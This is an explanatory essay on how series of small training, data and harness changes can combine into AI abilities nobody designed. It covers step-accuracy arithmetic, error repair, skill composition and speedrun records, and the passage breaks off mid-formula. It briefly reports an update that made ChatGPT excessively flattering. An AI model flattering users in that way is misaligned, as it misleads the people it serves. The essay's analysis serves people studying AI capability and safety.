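# How small changes to an AI system can add up to abilities that nobody designed

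## What does it mean for small changes to add up to an unplanned ability?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) improve their systems partly through long series of small changes, such as a new batch of training examples, an adjusted reward, a corrected line of training code, or a different default setting. Each change is limited, and engineers test and approve it for its own purpose. Together, the changes may give the system an ability that none of them was meant to produce. This matters for safety because people test most carefully for the abilities they expect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, AI risks are hard to manage partly because new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

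Small changes are only one possible explanation for such surprises, along with larger models and new training methods. To judge the small-changes explanation, a reader needs to know where in a system engineers can make small changes and what they check before releasing them.

### How developers build a system, and where they alter it

A language model is a neural network, which uses a very large collection of numbers called weights to predict what comes next in a text. The weights are set by a training program rather than written by a programmer. The program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the real continuation and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Engineers choose the text, the scoring and the procedure, and the model's abilities result from the adjusted weights. Because the model uses the same weights for many tasks, training for one purpose can also change how well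 it does other things.

The first and largest stage is pre-training, in which developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a broad range of information but has had little training as an assistant.

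A small change at this level can be a single extra dataset. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute. To help the models answer multiple-choice questions on varied subjects, the researchers picked Reddit forums with academic content, used another language model to rewrite posts and comments as quiz questions, and added 5.9 billion tokens (word fragments) of the result to a late stage of base training. The main pre-training run used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about a thousand times as many.

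Post-training is everything that follows this first pass. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring rule called a reward rates them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of whether the answer is right. An everyday change at this stage can be as small as adjusting the length of the examples. For the Olmo 3 version meant for ordinary conversation, Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the length of the answers in their preference data, which pair a better answer with a worse one, to encourage concise replies.

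A finished model still needs software around it before it can do much. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Engineers call the surrounding software a harness, or sometimes scaffolding. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where an agent is a system that can act through tools as well as answer. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) explains that the harness controls what text the model receives, which tools it may call, where the system stores its notes, how it recovers from a failure and when it may stop.

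Two changes that the AI company Anthropic made to Claude Code, its programming agent, show how ordinary small changes can be. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium in March 2026 because long spells of reasoning could make the screen appear frozen. In April they added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, asking for no more than 25 words between tool calls. Neither change altered the model's weights.

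*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a paper on coding agents, notes that developers change harness code much more often than they retrain models, and that a harness update can fundamentally alter what an agent does while the model stays the same. An ability can therefore appear or vanish between two versions that run on identical weights, and anyone who tracks only new models will miss some of the changes that add up to new abilities.

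Developers also keep working on a model after its release, fine-tuning it and connecting it to new databases without repeating pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that capabilities can accumulate across successive rounds of these changes. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the model keeps earlier gains unless later training has undone them.

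### What happens before a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) is one of the fuller public accounts of how a large company assembles an update. OpenAI published it after an update made ChatGPT too flattering, and the details of the process may have changed since then.

By then, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in about a year, each involving new post-training. Engineers often tested many minor adjustments to the training process independently, combined them into a single updated model and then evaluated that model for launch. Post-training began with a base model, which went through supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. The signals measured whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed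 the company's written specification of model behaviour, and whether users liked them. The relative weight of the signals shapes the model's final behaviour, so a small change to one weight can affect everything the other signals reward.

The combined model then went through several kinds of check:

- "offline" evaluations, meaning fixed test sets for mathematics, programming, chat and general usefulness;
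- hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt to use;
- safety evaluations, mostly for direct harm by malicious users, with further tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks where the model might be among the most capable;
- a trial with a small number of real users, whose ratings and preferences the company compared.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, called these evaluation steps standard practice and estimated that they produce hundreds of signals to check before a release. He was a core contributor to Olmo 3, so he knows such routines firsthand.

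Teams that train base models work in much the same way and explain their reasons more explicitly. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, tells teams to change nothing unless a test shows that the change helps or brings some other benefit with acceptable drawbacks. Engineers change one thing at a time and add each successful change to the baseline for the next test. For SmolLM3, a fairly small model, the team ran over 100 ablations, which are experiments that isolate one component or change to measure its effect. Ablations and debugging together took 161,280 hours of chip time, compared with 276,480 for the main training run. Even so, Hugging Face warns that components often interact in nonlinear ways and that no team has the time or computing power to explore every interaction.

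Ettinger and colleagues tested datasets individually and then in combination before training the finished model. To try out a dataset, they continued training on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of ordinary web text, and compared the result with a model that had continued on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, they considered 25 sources in this way, over 80 runs, and kept five. Promising datasets then went into "integration tests", full runs on a 100-billion-token mixture, which they repeated in five major rounds as new candidates came in. Developers do therefore check the combined effect of their changes, but mainly on the things they set out to improve, which in this case were mathematics, programming, question answering, instruction following and step-by-step reasoning.

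### Ability, tendency and emergence

A capability, or ability, is something a system can do when given a task, while a behavioural tendency is something it is inclined to do. A chatbot that can write a flattering birthday speech on request has a capability, while one that praises every business plan its users show it has a tendency. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to examine a model's "propensities", such as a tendency to make things up, as well as its capabilities. ChatGPT's flattery was a change of tendency, so it can show how approved changes combine badly, but it can't by itself show that they create a new ability.

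An unplanned capability is one that none of the changes behind it was meant to produce, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. This can be hard to judge when a change has a broad purpose. Suppose a developer trains a model on more programming exercises "to improve coding", and the model becomes good at repairing old accounting software. Hardly anyone would call that unplanned, since repairing software is coding. If the model also becomes good at breaking into computers, the answer is less obvious. The sensible test is whether an informed colleague would have counted the new ability as part of what engineers built and approved each change to do, though some cases will stay disputed.

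Researchers use a third term, emergent ability, for something else. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and concluded that nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. In their main case, models given a few worked examples of a task perform no better than chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, collects rival definitions going back to the nineteenth century and finds that this one is the most common in the academic literature. *Emergence* (2025), a review across several sciences, traces the underlying idea, that changes in quantity can produce changes in kind, to the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More is Different".

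This definition is based on model size and predictability, not on what the developers wanted. An ability can therefore be emergent even if a company spent a year trying to produce it. An unplanned ability may also develop gradually, with developers watching its score rise by a point a month. Researchers disagree about whether emergent abilities are as sudden or as unpredictable as the definition suggests.

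### Unplanned, unpredicted and sudden are different things

An AI ability can be unintended, unpredicted or sudden without being all three, as simple cases show. Accounts of surprising abilities often fail to distinguish these properties.

A chatbot without internet access cannot report today's weather. If an engineer connects it to a search tool, it gains that ability immediately, but the engineer both intended and expected the change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that systems that write working programs also help to create malware. By contrast with the engineer, anyone who trains a model to program better can foresee this ability without wanting it. The ability may also grow so gradually that no single version can be identified as the first to have it.

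A model's developers might collect more and more English web pages, a few of which happen to contain Welsh. The model's Welsh improves a little with each version, though nobody planned or predicted it. The developers have no Welsh test, so they find out only when a user in Cardiff writes in. In the opposite case, a team trains a model for months on one type of geometry problem without success, and then its score jumps within a week. The team was working towards this ability but was surprised by when it appeared.

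How sudden a change looks also depends on what we measure. A student whose test score rises by two marks a month fails every test until the score reaches the pass mark. The results jump from fail to pass even though the marks rise steadily, and a teacher could have used the marks to predict the month in which the student would pass.

### Four claims that evidence can test separately

The idea that small changes add up to abilities nobody designed contains four claims, and each could turn out false while others hold.

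1. Gains accumulate. Small improvements keep enough of their value, when engineers combine them and when they build the next version on top, for the total to go on growing. Some loss along the way would not refute this. It would count against the claim if combined systems were regularly no better than the best single change in them, or if each update destroyed about as much as it added. The check requires a fixed baseline, an older version that developers keep for comparison, because a comparison with last month's version reveals only last month's step.

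2. The total can cross into a new ability: at some point the system completes a kind of task at which all its predecessors failed. A supposed example falls if an older version also manages the task once somebody gives it clearer instructions, more attempts or a better harness, since the ability was then there already. It falls too if researchers trace the ability to one large step, such as a much bigger pre-training run, and find that taking the small changes out makes no difference.

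3. No change aimed at that ability. A single dataset, reward or practice environment built for the task would sink the claim in the case concerned. Confirming it is much harder, because that takes a complete list of the changes and their purposes, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of how most advanced models are developed as limited. Outsiders often have only the developer's word, and a developer may prefer to present a worrying ability as a by-product.

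4. Review and forecasting can miss it. Review means the checks that single changes and finished updates have to pass; forecasting means estimating a future version's abilities from those of earlier ones. The evidence against this claim would be a record of cases in which reviewers or forecasters named the ability, and roughly when it would come, before it appeared. A general warning that something new might emerge is too vague to count. If testers discover the ability in the finished model before its release, the forecast has failed and the review has worked.

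The claims about crossing into a new ability and about missing it are modest, because they are only about what can happen. One well-documented case would establish either claim, but not how often such a thing happens. The practical consequences depend on which claim fails. If somebody did aim at the ability, the developer has a planned ability that perhaps arrived early, and the remedy is better forecasting. If nobody aimed at it but forecasters saw it coming, testers have time to prepare.

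## How can slightly better steps make an impossible task possible?

A long task can fail at any of its steps, so a system that is good at each step may still be hopeless at the whole. The same arithmetic also runs the other way. Slightly better steps can turn a task that a system nearly always fails into one that it usually completes. Let p be the step accuracy, meaning the probability that the system gets one step right, and let n be the number of steps. If each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, the system gets two steps in a row right with probability p × p, and all n steps with probability

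$$p^n.$$

We can also ask how many steps the system can manage at a chosen success rate s. Setting $p^n = s$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula by assuming that step accuracy stays the same throughout the task, that an error at one step does not change the odds of an error at the next, and that the system never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task. They treat the formula as an illustration because real language models break all of these assumptions to some degree.

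### Ten small changes and a hundred-step task

Suppose a system gets 2% of its steps wrong. Engineers then make ten changes, none of them aimed at long tasks, and each cuts the remaining error rate by 15%.

| Changes made | Step error | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 82% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 1 | 1.70% | 84% | 18% | 40 steps |
| 5 | 0.89% | 91% | 41% | 78 steps |
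| 10 | 0.39% | 96% | 67% | 176 steps |

The score on a test of single steps rises from 98% to 99.6%. Success on the 100-step task rises from 13% to 67%, although the first change brings it only to 18%. The seventh of the ten changes takes the success rate past one half, but only because it comes seventh, as it is no better than the others. For a task of 1,000 steps, the chance of success rises from about one in 600 million to about one in 50. A tester who made a few hundred attempts with each version would call this longer task impossible for the old one and see a handful of successes with the new one.

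When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the step error, so halving the error doubles the horizon. Cutting the error from 2% to 1% raises single-step accuracy by one percentage point and doubles the horizon from 34 to 69 steps. The next doubling takes half a percentage point, and the one after that takes a quarter. Sinha and colleagues conclude that horizons can grow exponentially while short tests make progress appear to slow.

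The length of task a model can complete has no fixed limit, even though its accuracy on each step cannot exceed 100%. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks, so further improvements in models matter less and less to her. The other wants to hand over the longest job he can, so he keeps benefiting as models improve. They also estimate, on idealised assumptions, that halving a model's errors through scale alone takes about 90 times more training computation. The ten changes in the example halve the errors more than twice, so improvements that need little extra computation could be very valuable. However, the example optimistically assumes that each change keeps its full effect when combined with the other nine.

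### A task with nothing difficult in it

To see how real models carry out long chains of steps, Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total.

Seven open models were tested without written reasoning: Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. All except the two smallest did the first step almost perfectly. Yet within 15 turns, more than half of the runs contained a mistake even for the best model, Qwen3-32B. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns. The gap may be partly because the total starts at zero, so the first step is a lookup without any real addition. Larger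 models went longer without mistakes, and the gains showed no sign of tapering off, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller models lacked.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was below its starting level, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is most likely to continue with another error. Models with more than 200 billion weights largely overcame the problem of length but stayed sensitive to errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned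 in writing before they answered were not sensitive to earlier errors, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

Self-conditioning cannot explain the first mistake in a run, because there is no earlier mistake in the record. It matters in work where one mistake can be tolerated or repaired, because that mistake makes others more likely. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models could keep a counter that only went up by one each turn, so the decline depends on what each step requires as well as on the number of steps. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from invented records that weren't connected to an outside world. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, removing the mistake from its notes doesn't bring the file back, and the agent may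 do worse without knowing about the mistake.

Written reasoning made a much larger difference than model size when Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once. They looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion weights, could not handle more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Those models date from 2025, but *Think Fast* (2026) found that even the best models of mid-2026 could reliably follow only five or six linked lookups without written reasoning. This weakens the case that small changes explain long horizons, because training models to reason in writing was a large and deliberate change of method, and it accounts for most of the difference on this task.

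### How current models do on longer work

Small differences between models also grow with length in more realistic work. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) built 105 tasks in which an agent types commands into a working software environment. Most tasks have six segments, and later segments build on earlier ones. Of the six current models they tested, GLM-5.3-Flash had the lowest pass rate per segment, at 74%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest, at 88%. Over six segments, this gap of 14 percentage points widened to 31, with pass rates of 16% and 47%. These figures illustrate the arithmetic but do not test it, because Huang and colleagues calculated the rate per segment as a geometric average, which has to reproduce the final result when multiplied out.

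Their study also helps settle what should count as a step. A task may involve 300 commands and still be short, if the agent can write them all in one script without looking at any results. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish a task's work, the number of operations, from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because each depends on what the agent read in the previous one. In existing sets of automatically generated tasks, models could pass 94% of the solved tasks within three turns. Among tasks that people wrote or reviewed, only those with both much work and much depth were harder than the rest. The n in the chain model should therefore count dependent decisions rather than commands. Counting the turns an agent took would not work either, because, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes, repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into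 one of eighty.

The strongest models show the same decline with length. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing programs that produce working 3D scenes in which one event has to cause the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, both in the Claude Code harness, scored about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra in another harness, Codex CLI, had the smallest drop, so a model's horizon can depend on its harness.

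### Do agents fail at a steady rate?

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied a version of the chain model to METR's results. If every minute of human work carries the same risk of failure, an agent's success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, much as a radioactive sample decays by half over a fixed time. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should then be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. So agents are less reliable on moderately long tasks than the chain model predicts from their 50% horizons.

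Ord later dropped the assumption of a steady failure rate and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. But Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the horizon curves cannot establish this. Suppose each task has its own steady failure rate, high for some tasks and low for others. The agent completes long tasks mainly when their failure rate is low, so the average risk seems to fall with length even though it stays constant within each task.

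Zhao cites an analysis of repeated attempts by the same model at the same task in METR's data. In 83% of cases, all the attempts ended the same way, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. For the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases, Zhao's own estimates suggest that the risk of failure rises during a task. These estimates depend on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and in the newer release the result depends on how METR obtained the times that humans take to complete the tasks.

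Whether repeated attempts at a task give the same result matters more here than the exact shape of the curve. If a model fails the same task every time, it probably lacks a skill the task requires, rather than having bad luck at one of many steps. Reducing random slips won't help much in that case, and the model will succeed only after a change that supplies the missing skill. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, sensibly calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

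### Better steps without the expected gain

The most direct challenge comes from *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025), which measured single steps and chains on the same kind of problem. It linked school mathematics questions so that the answer to one became a number in the next. In the paper's example, the model works out a babysitter's pay, uses that to set the price of a wallet, and then uses the amount still needed to buy the wallet as the number of pages in a letter. *H1* reports the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small model that writes out its reasoning, before and after different kinds of reinforcement learning. The second row below is the chain model's prediction from the first column.

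| Accuracy by number of linked problems | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Prediction for the original model | 82.8% | 68.5% | 56.7% | 47.0% | 38.9% |
| After training on single problems | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| After training on chains of growing length | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The original model falls far short of the prediction. The effect of further training on single problems matters more for small changes. That training raised single-step accuracy by four percentage points, which should have raised success on five linked problems by about ten points, but the actual gain was 0.3 points. Training on chains that grew from one problem to five, with the same amount of computation, nearly tripled success on five linked problems.

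Motwani and colleagues explain the gap by adding a second factor to the chain. At each step the model must solve the problem, with probability p, and also carry the earlier results forward correctly, with probability σ. The probability of success through step j is then p × σ × (the probability of success through the previous step), and σ can differ from step to step. For two linked problems, the figures in the table imply that σ rose from 0.51 in the original model to 0.79 after training on chains, while p rose only from 0.83 to 0.86. Almost all of the improvement came from carrying results forward more reliably. Some of the original shortfall may have come from the questions themselves, since putting one answer into the next question can produce awkward numbers that make it harder.

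This result comes from one small model on one family of problems, and it does not refute the chain model for stronger systems. But it shows that developers can't rely on better single-step scores to produce long-task ability. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) gives a more extreme example from a model that predicts the effects of movements in a simulated space. In a long-distance planning test, the version with the largest one-step error succeeded 80% of the time, while the two more accurate versions succeeded 14% and 26% of the time. However, the test compared only three versions, and they also differed in how much of the past they could use.

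*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests agents on simulated scientific investigations, and their weak point seems to be memory. A strong model solved most short investigations but only 8 of the 14 with eight stages, while a scripted solver solved 13. In trials of even longer investigations, the agent had left part of its notebook unused in 29 of the 32 failed runs. A small change that made the agent write better notes might therefore improve results on long investigations more than a lot of progress on single questions would.

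### Noticing and repairing mistakes

In the chain model every error is fatal, but people get through long tasks by correcting themselves, and agents can do this too. Suppose again that a system errs on 2% of its steps, but that it now notices and repairs four errors out of five. Only 0.4% of its steps then do lasting damage, and success on the 100-step task is 67%, the same as after all ten changes in the earlier example. If the system has both the ten changes and the ability to repair errors, success reaches 92% and the 50% horizon grows to about 880 steps. (The calculation ignores the extra steps that repairs take.)

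Agents often recover from obvious mistakes. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on records of a stronger model working in a terminal, and varied the limit on how much of each record they kept. Raising the limit from about 4,000 to 12,000 tokens increased the number of successful attempts from 78 to 111. In 82 of those 111, the agent ran into a failure, worked out the cause and fixed it. Raising the limit again to 16,000 tokens brought no further successes and made successful runs longer. Up to a point, then, changing one training setting affected how well the agent could recover.

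Practice within a task also seems to help, mostly with familiar kinds of mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studied agents that had already made one error in a run. The agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) is more pessimistic, concluding that long runs fail because agents rarely catch or reverse a single early mistake. The findings are compatible if what matters is whether agents can see their mistakes. A failed command usually produces an error message, while a wrong figure in a spreadsheet produces none. Other mistakes are obvious but can't be undone, such as sending a message to the wrong person. An agent's raw error rate therefore can't be used directly in the formula. *CLASHarness* (2026) recorded tool errors on 0.3% to 1.6% of steps in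 15 recent models, but an agent may recover from a failed tool call by trying just once more.

Software around the model can also catch errors before they do harm. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a disk-moving puzzle of over a million steps by sampling several answers for each step and choosing among them by vote. Without corrections, a single model would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million to have an even chance of success. The voting needed only a change to the harness. But the puzzle suits this method unusually well, because it divides into tiny steps that each have a clear right answer, and few real jobs do.

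### When a task needs several different skills

The steps so far have been similar, but many tasks need several different skills. For example, an agent that repairs a program may have to read unfamiliar code, find the fault, write a correction and test it. If success at each step is independent of the others, the probability of completing the task is again a product, p₁ × p₂ × p₃ and so on, but each factor can now improve separately.

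If a task needs two skills that each work 20% of the time, it succeeds in 4% of attempts. Raising either skill to 80% lifts the total to only 16%, while raising both lifts it to 64%. Two teams could make these changes for unrelated reasons, and neither would see much of the new ability in its own test. Nobody planned the result, but anyone who measured both skills and knew that the task needed them could easily predict it. A single weak skill can also hold back the whole task. If four skills work 95% of the time and a fifth only 5%, the task succeeds in 4% of attempts. Raising the fifth to 90% lifts that to 73%, so the last change seems to have created an ability that mostly depended on the other four.

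Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this pattern with image generators in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. They trained small models on pictures of simple objects that varied in shape, colour and size, left out some combinations, then asked for the missing ones. Success on the unseen combinations appeared suddenly, because it depended on the product of the models' performance on each separate skill. The experiment is simple enough to make the mechanism clear, but it cannot show how much of the progress in large language models works the same way.

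In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) assume that each piece of text draws on a random handful of basic skills, and that a model's prediction errors reflect failures in those skills. Researchers have found that prediction errors fall in a regular way as models get larger. From this, Arora and Goyal derive that making a model about ten times larger, with training data to match, lets it combine twice as many skills at the same level of competence. The intuition is similar to the chain model, where halving the error doubles the number of steps. With 1,000 basic skills there are more than eight trillion possible sets of five, so a model that can handle most of them must have learnt to combine skills it never saw together. The assumption that text mixes skills at random is the theory's weak point, since real writing uses some combinations constantly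 and others hardly ever.

Later experiments tested the prediction more directly. In *Skill-Mix* (2023), Yu, Kaur and colleagues picked skills at random, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and asked models for a short text on a given topic that showed all of them. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, and the researchers calculated that it was unlikely to have seen many of those combinations in training. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), some of the same researchers fine-tuned smaller models on texts that combined two or three skills. The models also got better at combining four and five, though the fine-tuning texts had no examples of this. Together with Motwani and colleagues' results, this suggests that combining skills is partly a skill of its own. A developer who improves that skill for one purpose may also make the model better at combinations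 that nobody had in mind.

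## Do small improvements keep their value when they are combined?

In the hundred-step example, each of ten changes cut the remaining errors by 15%, regardless of the other nine. Real changes may interfere with each other, or two may fix the same weakness. The best public evidence on how much of their value they keep when combined comes from training small language models, where an experiment can take minutes and anyone with a few chips can repeat it.

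### A public contest with 77 records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets the target as a loss of at most 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and 3.28 means that the geometric average of the probabilities it gives to the correct next token is about 3.8%. The contest started from a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes to train a copy of the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, with 124 million weights. Contestants may change the model's design, the training procedure and the code, but not the text. They must also repeat their runs enough times that luck alone would produce the result less than one time in a hundred.

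According to METR, 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026 and cut training time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Each record made training about 4.6% faster on average. The total is so large because speed-ups multiply. If the gains added instead, 77 records would make training only about four and a half times as fast.

The average hides a wide spread, as a few entries from Jordan's list of records show.

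| Record | Main change | Time | Speed-up over the record before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate and a newer way to encode word positions | 31.4 min | 1.43× |
| 3 | Muon, a new rule for adjusting the weights | 24.9 min | 1.26× |
| 5 | Four changes at once, mostly to the model's design | 15.2 min | 1.47× |
| 7 | A newer version of the PyTorch programming library | 12.0 min | 1.09× |
| 12 | A new library for attention, which relates each word to earlier ones | 5.03 min | 1.43× |
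| 18 | One constant lowered from 30 to 15 | 3.4 min | 1.05× |

Five of the first twelve records (numbers 2, 3, 5, 9 and 12) together made training five times as fast, which is nearly half of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale. The 65 records after number 12 sped up training by a further factor of 3.5, or about 2% each. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes from this later phase, each of which saved between half a second and four seconds by a rough estimate.

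With help from Claude Code, METR also sorted the records by how inventive they were. Shallow changes, such as a library upgrade or a tuned setting, and moderate ones, which take some expertise, together account for a factor of about 21. Because the factors multiply, the deeper ideas account for 31 divided by 21, or about 1.5. When the techniques are grouped by origin, those that contestants took directly from a paper or library contributed a factor of 6.7, those they adapted contributed 3.0, and those they invented for the contest contributed 1.6.

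An idea described as "shallow" can still have a large effect or depend on substantial work by others, though. Record 12 cut the time by 30%, mainly because a contestant moved the code to a sophisticated library that somebody else had just released. METR names only one idea as a breakthrough, the Muon optimizer of record 3, which the developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. So the contest shows many modest contributions multiplying into a large total, but contestants could draw on years of larger work by others.

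The list of records also leaves out the failures. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% of speed costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that this figure is based partly on interviews with two of the most active contributors, who spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. Some changes did nothing because of a bug that people had missed for months. An AI agent called Station discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings.

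Contestants have kept finding improvements. In June 2026, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reported that an automated research system had lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. The new record program is almost 35 times as fast as the original.

### Letting AI agents search for small changes

Karpathy tried a similar search on nanochat, his own project for training small chat models. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he used a system he called autoresearch to let an AI coding agent experiment continuously for two days. The agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a retelling of Karpathy's post, adds that the agent found them on a model with 12 layers and that their gains were additive. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a model with 24 layers. The time needed to match GPT-2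 fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, an average of about 0.6% per change.

That test shows that the combination works on a model other than the one the agent tuned. A single test of all 20 changes together can't show how much of each change's separate gain survived.

Karpathy described a second round in a comment on Hacker News. He told the agent to look for ideas in the speedrun, and the time fell again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Two of the additions that helped, the "smear gate" and the "backout" connection, are on the list of sixteen speedrun changes, with estimated savings of 1.5 and 2 seconds. So small changes that one group had found for one model still had some value in another model that already had a different set of changes.

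Other settings do not carry over from smaller models to larger ones. Earlier in the nanochat project, the batch size, which is the amount of text the program processes between adjustments to the weights, was half a million tokens. According to Mintlify's copy of the project's documentation, this was right for a model with 12 layers but too low for one with 26. Doubling it helped cut training time by 5.2%.

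Jordan checked the speedrun in a similar way in October 2024, when the record for the small model was 12 to 13 minutes, about 3.5 times as fast as at the start. He applied the same methods to a model with 1.5 billion weights. It matched the largest version of GPT-2 on a test of everyday reasoning for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold reduction. Most of the gain therefore remained in a model twelve times as large. Jordan still agrees with critics that some of the speedrun's methods probably won't work at larger scale.

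The AI company Prime Intellect ran the largest of these searches on a separate track of the speedrun, where contestants may change only the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), the starting values and related settings. Entries are scored by the number of training steps, and fewer is better. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the coding agents Codex and Claude Code carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry's 2,990.

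In a late round of the search, Claude Code removed components one at a time and retuned some settings. This saved about 20 steps, a third of that small margin, because several components had been hurting performance. Each had been added because it seemed to help at the time. Prime Intellect found that the agents were good at stacking methods but rarely tried to remove any, and that they had a poor grasp of how components interact. When the company required every idea to be new, the agents could not improve on their starting point.

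Prime Intellect repeated the experiment in August 2026 with 18 models, 153 runs and no internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that almost all the models found similar ideas, and that the better ones differed mainly in how they tested them. After each successful addition, the strongest models tested the existing components again and dropped any that no longer helped. Their runs include several clear cases of interaction:

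- Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a new normalisation step had made them useless.
- Opus 5 went back to a setting that it had already tuned, and under the new recipe a different value gave a new record.
- Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped and began to test pairs that were worse separately but better together.

Fable 5 reduced the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, the best result of any model, though the human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from such a contest would be useful in real training. But the cases show that a change has no fixed value of its own, since the same change can set a record one week and bring no improvement the next.

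### Why separate gains multiply to the wrong total

To put a number on such interactions, researchers need a common unit. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computation the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method reaches some level of performance with computation C, and the new method reaches the same level with

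$$\frac{C}{f(C)},$$

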